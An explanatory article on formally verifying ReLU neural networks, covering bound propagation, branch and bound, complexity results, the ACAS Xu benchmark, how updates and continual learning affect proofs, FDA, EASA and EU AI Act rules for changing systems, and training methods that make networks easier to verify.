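# Verifying neural networks that keep learning, and training networks that are easier to verify

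## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The field borrows its methods from the verification of ordinary software, and since 2020 researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, in which thirteen tools took part. Most applications are ones where a rare error could do serious harm, such as collision avoidance for aircraft, control of robots and vehicles, power grids, and medical advice.

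Most of these proofs concern a network that has finished learning, but many systems keep learning. A robot adapts to a new task, a model that predicts traffic adapts to a particular driver, and a company retrains its classifier every month. Each change produces a different network, which the old proof doesn't cover. Some researchers respond by training networks whose properties are quick to prove, so that engineers can prove them again after each change. Others look for guarantees that still hold after the network changes.

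### Weights, neurons and specifications

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as f(Ax + b), where x is the input, the matrix A holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and its bias, and applies the activation function f to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. Most work on verification assumes that f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a sum z into max(0, z). ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, and the neuron is called "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

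Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(2 − x)
- y = w·h1 + h2, with the weight w = 1

Suppose y is a command to a motor and must never exceed 4.2. The sentence "for every x in [−1, 1], y is at most 4.2" is a specification, which defines a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. In general, a network f meets a specification with input set X and allowed outputs Y if f(X) ⊆ Y.

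Many desirable properties cannot be written in this form. Bollig's example is a classifier that should recognise dogs. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and if someone could, they would hardly need the network. Engineers can specify narrower properties, such as that a small change to an image leaves its label unchanged, that a credit decision ignores a sensitive feature, or that a controller keeps some quantity below a threshold. A proof shows only that the network meets its specification, so the proof's value is limited by how useful that specification is.

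Another of Bollig's small networks shows how badly a few tests can mislead. Its three hidden neurons have untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to compute roughly the larger of its two inputs. But for (−10, −10) it returns 0.07 rather than something close to −10.

Verifiers check whether X contains a counterexample, meaning an input whose output lies outside Y. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. The result is called SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, so UNSAT means the specification holds.

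### Bounding every neuron

There are infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1, so a verifier has to work with ranges. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value a neuron can take. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound, then adds the products and the bias. To find the lower bound, it does the same with the inputs' upper and lower bounds swapped. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

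In the example, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h1 lies between 0 and 1.5. Similarly, 2 − x lies between 1 and 3, so h2 does too. Adding the two upper bounds shows that y is at most 4.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays within the limit of 4.2.

The slack arises because separate intervals for h1 and h2 don't record that the two neurons share an input. The neuron h1 reaches 1.5 only at x = 1, and h2 reaches 3 only at x = −1, so no single x does both. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a case in which IBP's output range is twice as wide as the true range after only two linear layers, and the error compounds with depth.

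A better method carries formulas in place of numbers: for each neuron, one straight-line function of the inputs that stays below it and one that stays above. Linear layers need no approximation. For ReLU, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases by the range [l, u] of the neuron's input z:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output equals z.
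- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the verifier cannot tell whether the neuron is on or off. It encloses the bent ReLU function between a chord above, u(z − l)/(u − l), and a line αz below, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

A neuron of the last kind is called unstable, and the method loses accuracy only at unstable neurons. In the example, h2 is always on, while h1 is unstable with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The chord gives h1 ≤ 0.75(x + 1). Hence y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) + 2 − x = 2.75 − 0.25x, which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 3. Linear bounds therefore prove the specification in a single pass, and 3 is also the true maximum. The bound is rarely this tight in larger networks, because every unstable neuron can add a gap between the chord and the neuron's actual output, and the gaps accumulate through the layers. Some training methods are therefore designed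 to leave fewer neurons unstable.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds come out too loose, a verifier can divide the input set and bound each part separately, because smaller ranges give tighter bounds. If a part still resists, the verifier divides it again. This is branch and bound. In the example the natural cut is at x = −0.5, where h1 switches on:

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | Interval bound on y | True maximum of y |
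|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (no split) | 0 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

Both parts stay below 4.2 and together they cover every x, so the specification holds. Plain intervals are now enough, though they take two calculations. The true values in the last column come from the formulas. Left of the cut, y equals 2 − x, which reaches 3 at x = −1, and right of it, x cancels and y is 2.5 throughout. The list of cases with their bounds is a certificate, which someone who distrusts the verifier can check without repeating the search that produced it.

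A verifier can also split on a neuron, checking separately the case where it is on and the case where it is off. With k unstable neurons, this produces at most 2^k cases. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds the exact extreme. If the limit on y were 3 instead of 4.2, the interval bound of 4 in the last row would not prove that y stays within it. But with h1 fixed on, y = (x + 0.5) + (2 − x) = 2.5, which is below 3.

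A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, since it may return "unknown", as IBP did at 4.5. It becomes complete if the verifier also splits on the neurons and does an exact linear calculation once all of them are fixed.

Practical verifiers run their fastest steps first. Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence for control problems in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. It starts with a gradient-guided search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it makes one pass of bound propagation. It branches only if the bounds are inconclusive, handling tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out before it reaches an answer, even α,β-CROWN returns "unknown", so completeness guarantees an answer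 only when there is no time limit.

### Why exact verification is hard

Probably no algorithm can avoid the doubling of cases for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

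The argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of n clauses, each joining three conditions by "or", for instance "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes 1 − x expresses "not". A clause with the three values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

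1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 if all are false. The output adds up the clauses. It can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could quickly decide what the output can reach could quickly solve 3-SAT.

A remaining difficulty is that network inputs are real numbers, and an input of 0.4 is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these neurons let other values through and replaced them with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, where Katz and colleagues had used the offending input itself as the short evidence without showing that such an input can always be written in few digits.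 Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the neurons, because fixing that pattern leaves only a linear program. Their proof shows that the ReLUs make the problem hard, not the infinite number of possible inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Simplifying the network in other ways mostly does not help. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and a single output that must stay below an upper limit. The motor example has this form, with fewer inputs and neurons. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a hardness proof for deep networks only four neurons wide. The hard cases also do not depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added small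 random noise to every weight and bias. He proved that no sound and complete verifier can then be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

Verification is easier when a network has few inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, showed that for shallow networks, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. With few inputs, the neurons divide the input space into a manageable number of regions, and the network is linear on each one. A network with one input and two neurons has at most three regions, which is why the motor example is easy.

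The hardness results all concern the worst case. Soltanalian says that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and verifiers do settle many questions about real networks. The worst case still explains an asymmetry between disproving and proving a property that matters in practice. One input is enough to show that a property fails, but showing that it holds may require checking a number of cases that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

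The link to 3-SAT is also useful for testing verifiers, which are programs and contain bugs. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles as ReLU networks, half of them solvable, so the organisers know every correct answer beforehand. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools in the main track of the 2026 competition had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The count was 1 for α,β-CROWN and 955 for Agate, an early prototype with a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds at every step, so an answer very close to the limit can change with the software that evaluates it.

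### Two standard test cases

The best-known benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about fitting it into certified avionics. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

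Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with their tool Reluplex. One states that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. As in the motor example, this is an upper limit on one output. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days, and about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300. After splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the tool could often settle all the others from their bounds. The 2026 competition still used the ten properties, as 186 separate questions, and allowed 116 seconds for each.

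Local robustness, the other standard case, needs no knowledge of the application. A network is locally robust at an input x0, for a radius δ, if it gives the same label to x0 and to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most δ. For a photograph labelled "dog", this means that changing each pixel by at most δ never changes the label. The property can be stated without defining a dog, but it covers only the chosen neighbourhoods and does not guarantee that the original label is correct.

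Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five points. At the first point, they found a counterexample within a radius of δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists within δ = 0.025. At the fifth point, the network was robust for every radius they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. A wider box leaves more neurons unstable, which can make the proof slower. Proofs can still take too long for image classifiers, even those trained to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such networks. It left 2,994 questions unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

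### What a proof covers once the system changes

Another of the ten properties was false. Reluplex found an input on which one ACAS Xu network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix this. But retraining would change the weights, so every proof about that network would have to be redone, including the proofs of properties that had held.

In the motor example, the certificate's two cases cover every x, but only for w = 1. If w changes to 2.2 and everything else stays the same, then at x = 1 the neurons give h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 1, so y = 2.2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4.3, and the specification fails.

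The word "update" covers two different ways of changing a network's weights after deployment. In continuous online learning, the system adjusts its weights while it is in use, perhaps after every observation, so there is no natural pause in which to run a verifier. In periodic retraining, engineers collect data, train a new version offline and release it. They may have hours or weeks to verify the new version while the old one keeps running, but the weights may also have changed much more.

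The inputs can also shift while the weights stay fixed. The old proof is still valid, but it covers a region the inputs have left. For example, the motor network with w = 1 is safe on [−1, 1], but if the sensor drifts until x = −3, then h1 = 0, h2 = 5 and y = 5. This happens constantly with local robustness, because each new video frame is a new point x0 and therefore a new verification problem for the same network.

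*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) covers changes in both weights and inputs with one formula. At each time t, the current network f_t must map the current input set X_t into the currently allowed outputs Y_t, or f_t(X_t) ⊆ Y_t. Proving safety before deployment would mean showing that every network that might arise maps every input that might occur to outputs that are allowed at all times. This is often intractable, and it may be false even if the system would have been safe at each step. Wei and Liu propose to verify the formula at every step, before anything downstream uses the output, and to stop the system for repair if the check fails. Verification then has to keep pace with the learning. This is conceivable because the problem usually changes little from one step to the next, so some of the earlier work may still apply.

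## Deciding what may change and what must stay true

Before training a network that will keep learning, engineers have to decide what may change after deployment and which properties must hold regardless. If they skip this step, a single proof made before release has to cover everything the system could ever learn. Wei and Liu state this requirement as

f_t′(⋃ X_t) ⊆ ⋂ Y_t for every time t′.

Here ⋃ X_t contains the inputs from all times, and ⋂ Y_t contains only the outputs allowed at all times. Each network must therefore be checked on inputs that may occur only while a different network is running, and against output limits that may apply only then.

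The motor example shows how a safe system can fail this condition. Suppose the network starts the day with w = 1 and has learned w = 2.2 by the afternoon. By then its sensor covers a smaller range, and the warm motor tolerates less:

| | Weight w | Inputs x | Limit on y | True maximum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | −1 to 1 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Afternoon | 2.2 | −1 to 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| One proof in advance | 1 and 2.2 | −1 to 1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

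The motor is safe in both periods, but the advance proof fails at w = 2.2 and x = 1, a combination that never occurs. Real cases are harder because the later weights depend on data the system hasn't yet received, so the designer doesn't know them. The union of inputs can also be enormous. Wei and Liu point out that for an object detector watching a video stream, it would include every image the camera might record.

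Proving the specification in advance becomes realistic once engineers restrict what can happen. With the original inputs, the largest output for any w is the greater of 3 and 1.5w + 1. This stays within the original limit of 4.2, so the specification holds, as long as w is at most about 2.13. This one calculation covers every network in that range, and the system may learn any of those weights.

### Which weights may move, and how often

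The simplest restriction is to let only the last layer learn, which Wei and Liu treat as a special case of network updates. The hidden neurons then behave as before, so the ranges computed for them remain valid. For a fixed input, the output is also a linear function of the last layer's weights. So if the specification consists of linear limits on the outputs, and two settings of the last layer both meet it, every weighted average of the two meets it as well. However, the system can only recombine features that its hidden layers already compute.

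Changes to hidden layers are harder to follow because they move the points at which neurons switch on. In the motor example with w = 1, raising the bias of h1 from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the true maximum of y at 3. But the old certificate splits the inputs at x = −0.5, and to the right of that split h1 can now reach 1.8 while h2 can reach 2.5. The interval bound becomes 4.3, above the limit of 4.2, so the old list of cases no longer proves the property, even though the property still holds.

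The time between updates determines which proofs there is time to run. A team that retrains once a month could repeat all 41 of Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu proofs, which took less than five days in total. A controller that changes its weights ten times a second would have a tenth of a second for each proof. One compromise is to keep the verified network in service while a copy learns continuously, and to swap in the copy only after a proof succeeds. The system then adapts more slowly, but the engineers have time to finish the proof.

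The number of different networks matters too. If 200 hospitals receive the same update every week, engineers have 52 networks a year to verify. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients and changes weekly, they have 10,400.

### Which kind of property to keep

A proof that a network meets a specification rules out even very rare failures within the input set. Engineers often care about other things too, which need different evidence.

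Average accuracy is the share of future inputs that the network gets right. Proving it would require a precise description of which inputs will occur, how often, and what the right answers are, so engineers estimate it from a sample instead. If they draw 10,000 independent test cases from the conditions of use, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the measured accuracy being off by more than two percentage points is below 0.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody used the test cases to build the network. Repeated updates can break this assumption. If engineers accept or reject every update by its score on the same 10,000 cases, they gradually select for networks that happen to do well on those cases. The average can also rise while the network gets worse on some rare and dangerous input.

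For a controller, the usual concern is closed-loop stability. The network's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input, and the machine should settle where it is meant to. Limits on single outputs don't guarantee this. For example, suppose a machine's error x changes to x + u at each step, and the controller chooses u = −2.5x, capped at 4.2 in either direction. Starting from x = 1, the error goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then alternates between −1.95 and 2.25 forever, so the machine never settles even though every command respects the limit. A stability proof must therefore cover the network and the machine together, usually by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that shrinks at every step. If the weights adapt while the controller runs, the proof must also cover the learning rule, because it is part of the loop.

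Engineers can also require that a new network stay close to the old one, so that |f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the set. A verifier can treat the two networks as one larger network that runs both on the same input and returns the difference, so this requirement becomes an ordinary specification for the larger network. In the motor example, changing w from 1 to 1.4 adds 0.4·h1 to the output, which is at most 0.6. The old output never exceeds 3, so engineers can conclude that the new one never exceeds 3.6 without analysing the new network separately.

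Requiring agreement with the old network is attractive for tasks such as recognising dogs, where we can't define a correct answer, because the old network's answers can serve as the standard. But it also preserves the old network's mistakes. Requiring agreement everywhere would have made it impossible to repair the faulty ACAS Xu network by retraining it. Engineers must exempt the regions they want to correct, so they need to know where those regions are.

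### Properties that nobody can write down yet

Many requirements, such as recognizing dogs, have no formal specification. Engineers who verify image classifiers can at least verify local robustness.

Most of what people want from language models falls into the gap. A user wants true answers, but truth depends on the world as well as on the text. A developer wants the model to help chemistry students and to refuse poisoners, but both may type the same question. One workaround is to train a second network to score how harmful answers are, and then to prove that the score stays low for some set of prompts. Any error in the second network carries over to the proof, so a proven low score may reveal little about actual harm.

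Engineers can specify only a narrower set of properties for a language model. They can require that its output is valid in some data format, that it calls only tools from a fixed list, or that it never orders a payment above a certain sum. Ordinary software that checks the model's output can enforce most of these rules whatever the weights are, so they still hold after any update without a proof about the network. Everything else needs testing, monitoring and human judgement, however good verifiers become.

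### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

Regulators of safety-critical products also have to decide which changes need fresh evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application. Congress added this option to the law in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current advice on using it for AI. The December 2024 version, which has the same title, explains the plan's three parts in detail, and the current version keeps them. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that the plan is optional.

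The manufacturer lists the intended changes in the Description of Modifications. The FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The manufacturer also states whether software will install the changes automatically, whether all devices will receive the same version, and how often updates will come, from once a year or less to continuously. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. A certified weight region, such as "w is at most 2.13" in the motor example, would be one precise way to define such a boundary.

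The Modification Protocol describes how the manufacturer will carry out each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updating devices. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a new version fails to meet them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install that version, unless an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling an update back.

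Each new version must be compared with the original device as well as the previous version to catch gradual decline. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, performance could drop twenty points over ten updates without any version failing a test.

In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control.

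One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor for intensive care. Its model reads signals such as the electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the model detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. In a second version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan included neither the claim nor a method for testing it, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

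A formal proof could be one of the acceptance criteria in such a plan, but it could not replace the clinical data. Sensitivity is an average over patients, so it has to be estimated from a sample of them. The FDA describes performance evaluation in terms of study designs, metrics and statistical tests, and it uses "verification" in the broader engineering sense, which includes testing. A verifier could prove properties that samples cannot establish, for example that within a stated range of readings, a lower blood oxygen value never switches an alarm off.

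A manufacturer who relies on a proof should decide in advance what to do when the verifier returns "unknown". In the FDA's ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, and that alone required a new application. Replacing an inconclusive proof with extra tests could also require one. Although the guidance is not binding, a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized.

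### Aviation: no learning in operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is much stricter. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, offers guidance on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and some first objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. Its central idea is "learning assurance", EASA's term for planned work to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

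EASA also restricts where such components may go. Aviation authorities grade equipment by how much harm a failure could do, and level A is the most critical for airborne equipment. For now, EASA will accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It cites little operational experience and the lack of an agreed way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives.

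In November 2025 EASA turned these ideas into proposed rules, NPA 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it does not permit continuous or online learning during operations "in certified environments". Developers are to retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented process. NASA has flown an F-15 research aircraft with a neural network that adapted in flight, but the proposal would not allow this in a certified aircraft.

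Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed in June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) describes the additions in this issue as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. A reinforcement learning agent can do all its trial-and-error learning in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself mean allowing learning in flight.

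The ban on learning in operation makes formal proofs easier to use. Each approved version has fixed weights, so an ordinary proof covers it, and the team has time to verify the next version before release. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model performs its function, generalises and is robust. An applicant can answer part of the robustness question with a proof of local robustness. Generalisation concerns performance on data nobody has seen yet, so the evidence for it has to be statistical.

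The authority would also need to trust the verifier, which may contain bugs. EASA sensibly proposes that an AI-based tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output unchecked. The same reasoning would favour verifiers that produce a certificate that can be checked independently.

### The EU AI Act: changes determined in advance

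The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they go on the market. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment before then, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to also cover the technical solutions that keep the system in compliance as it changes.

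This resembles the FDA's plan, and a proof about a range of weights would fit the documentation well. If a provider showed that every network within the range meets a robustness specification, and that the software rejects any update that leaves the range, the assessor could check both facts once, before any learning takes place. The proof would cover only the properties in the specification, however, and the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

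Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk is specific to learning systems. For instance, if a lender's model refuses loans to some group, the lender never learns which of those people would have repaid. A verifier could prove that the model ignores a particular sensitive feature, but not that the loop is harmless. That depends on how applicants and the lender respond over months or years, which no specification of the network's inputs and outputs describes.

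Providers do not have to meet these obligations yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery (National Law Review, 2026), the obligations now start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For aviation, the Act instead applies through the EU's aviation rules, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act.

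The delay gives European standards bodies time to write the standards for the Act. A provider who follows a published standard will benefit from a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The standards could therefore determine how useful formal proofs are under the Act. If a standard lets providers use a proof of a defined property as evidence of robustness, they will know what to prove. Otherwise, each provider will have to persuade an assessor that the property it proved is the one the law requires.

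## Training networks that exact verifiers can settle faster

Engineers need a proof to finish before the network's next update arrives. One way to save time is to train the network so that existing verifiers have less work to do. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call this co-design. Most networks have more weights than their task needs, so many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and training can favour the ones that are easier to verify.

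Xiao and colleagues used a complete verifier that translates each question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear conditions in which every unstable neuron has an extra variable that must be 1 (on) or 0 (off). A general-purpose solver then searches the combinations by branch and bound. Removing weights makes each linear calculation smaller, and removing one unstable neuron halves the maximum number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) extends this rule to activation functions made of K straight pieces, where removing an unstable neuron divides the number of cases by K.

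### Removing weights and neurons

L1 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss equal to the sum of the weights' absolute values times a small constant. A weight then stays large only if it improves accuracy enough to offset the penalty, so many weights shrink almost to zero. Xiao and colleagues also set every weight smaller than 0.001 to exactly zero.

Smaller weights also make neurons more stable, because they narrow the range of each neuron's input. In the motor example, the input to h1 is x + 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Halving the weight between x and h1 changes this input to 0.5x + 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 1, so h1 is always on.

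The networks in these experiments had already gone through adversarial training. At each step, an attack program searches for a small change to a training image that makes the network fail, and the network then trains on the changed image. This training shrinks the weights somewhat. In a linear network, changing every pixel by up to δ can move an output by as much as δ times the sum of the absolute weights, so resisting the attack amounts to L1 regularisation. But the effect was too weak to make exact verification practical.

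Neurons can also be removed. Xiao and colleagues counted how many training images switch each neuron on. If fewer than 10 per cent did, they replaced the neuron's output with zero. If fewer than 10 per cent left it off, they removed the ReLU and passed the sum through unchanged. In the motor example, h1 is off for a quarter of the inputs between −1 and 1, so this rule would keep it. With a bias of 0.85, it would be off for only 7.5 per cent, and the rule would make it linear, changing the output by at most 0.15, at x = −1.

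### A loss that rewards stable neurons

A neuron is stable if the bounds l and u on its input have the same sign. Training can't reward this directly, because the condition is either true or false, and gradient descent needs a quantity that improves gradually as the weights change. Xiao and colleagues therefore add −tanh(1 + l·u) to the loss for each neuron, and call the sum of these terms the ReLU-stability loss, or RS loss. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the penalty is close to 1 for a neuron whose input range extends far to both sides of zero, and close to −1 for one that is safely on or off.

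In the motor example, h1 has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. Their product is −0.75, so its loss is −tanh(0.25), or about −0.24. The neuron h2 has bounds 1 and 3 and a loss of almost −1, which leaves little to gain. Training can make h1 stable by moving its bias in either direction:

| Bias of h1 | Range of h1's input | RS loss of h1 | Output y | Interval bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original) | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.24 | 2.5 to 3 | 4.5 |
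| 1 (always on) | 0 to 2 | −0.76 | 3 for every x | 5 |
| −1 (always off) | −2 to 0 | −0.76 | 2 − x, from 1 to 3 | 3 |

With a bias of 1, a verifier that carries formulas finds y = (x + 1) + (2 − x) = 3 exactly. Plain intervals still treat h1 and h2 as unrelated, so their upper bound rises from 4.5 to 5, further above the limit of 4.2. Stability therefore helps a verifier that splits on neurons or cancels terms, but not necessarily one that relies on plain intervals.

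Xiao and colleagues faced the same problem in training, since they needed l and u for every neuron at every step. They tried plain intervals and an improved version that cancels terms passing through neurons that are always on. In the third layer of one network trained with the RS loss, plain intervals overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5 per cent and the improved version by 29.4 per cent. An overestimate is safe because the loss still covers every unstable neuron, but the loss also applies needlessly to some stable ones. The improved version needs more memory, so they used plain intervals for their larger networks.

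For verifiers that do rely on intervals, *T4V*, by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, proposes a different target, which is for all the weights in a layer to have the same sign. The interval bound in the motor example is loose because x enters h1 with weight 1 and h2 with weight −1. If h2 were ReLU(2 + x), both neurons would reach their maximum at x = 1 and the bound would be exact. Lin and colleagues prove that for a chain of linear layers with same-sign weights, computing intervals layer by layer gives bounds as tight as multiplying the layers together first. In one of their examples with mixed signs, the layer-by-layer range is ±0.28, while the true range is ±0.08.

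The training method penalises negative weights more heavily than positive ones, but doesn't force every weight to be positive. Doing so would severely restrict the network, because raising an input could then never lower any output. On handwritten digits, the penalty let the verifier finish on up to about 90 per cent of images for networks with two hidden layers. With five hidden layers, the results varied widely between training runs.

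### The 2018 results

Xiao and colleagues tested their methods on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits in grey) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit. The next table shows the effect of adding the methods one after another on MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

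| Method added | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Set-up time (s) | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 |
| L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 | 22 |
| Pruning small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 | 12 |
| Pruning ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

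L1 regularisation, a decades-old statistical technique, made by far the largest difference. The times in the top row aren't directly comparable with the others, because Xiao and colleagues checked only 100 images there, with up to an hour for each, but 10,000 images in the other rows, with up to two minutes for each. Certified accuracy was still far lower in the top row, even though the verifier had thirty times as long per image.

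The RS loss cut solving time thirteenfold. Total verification time fell only about threefold, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, because the verifier also spends time computing bounds and setting up the program. With more weight on the RS loss, solving was 65 times faster than without the loss, but test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

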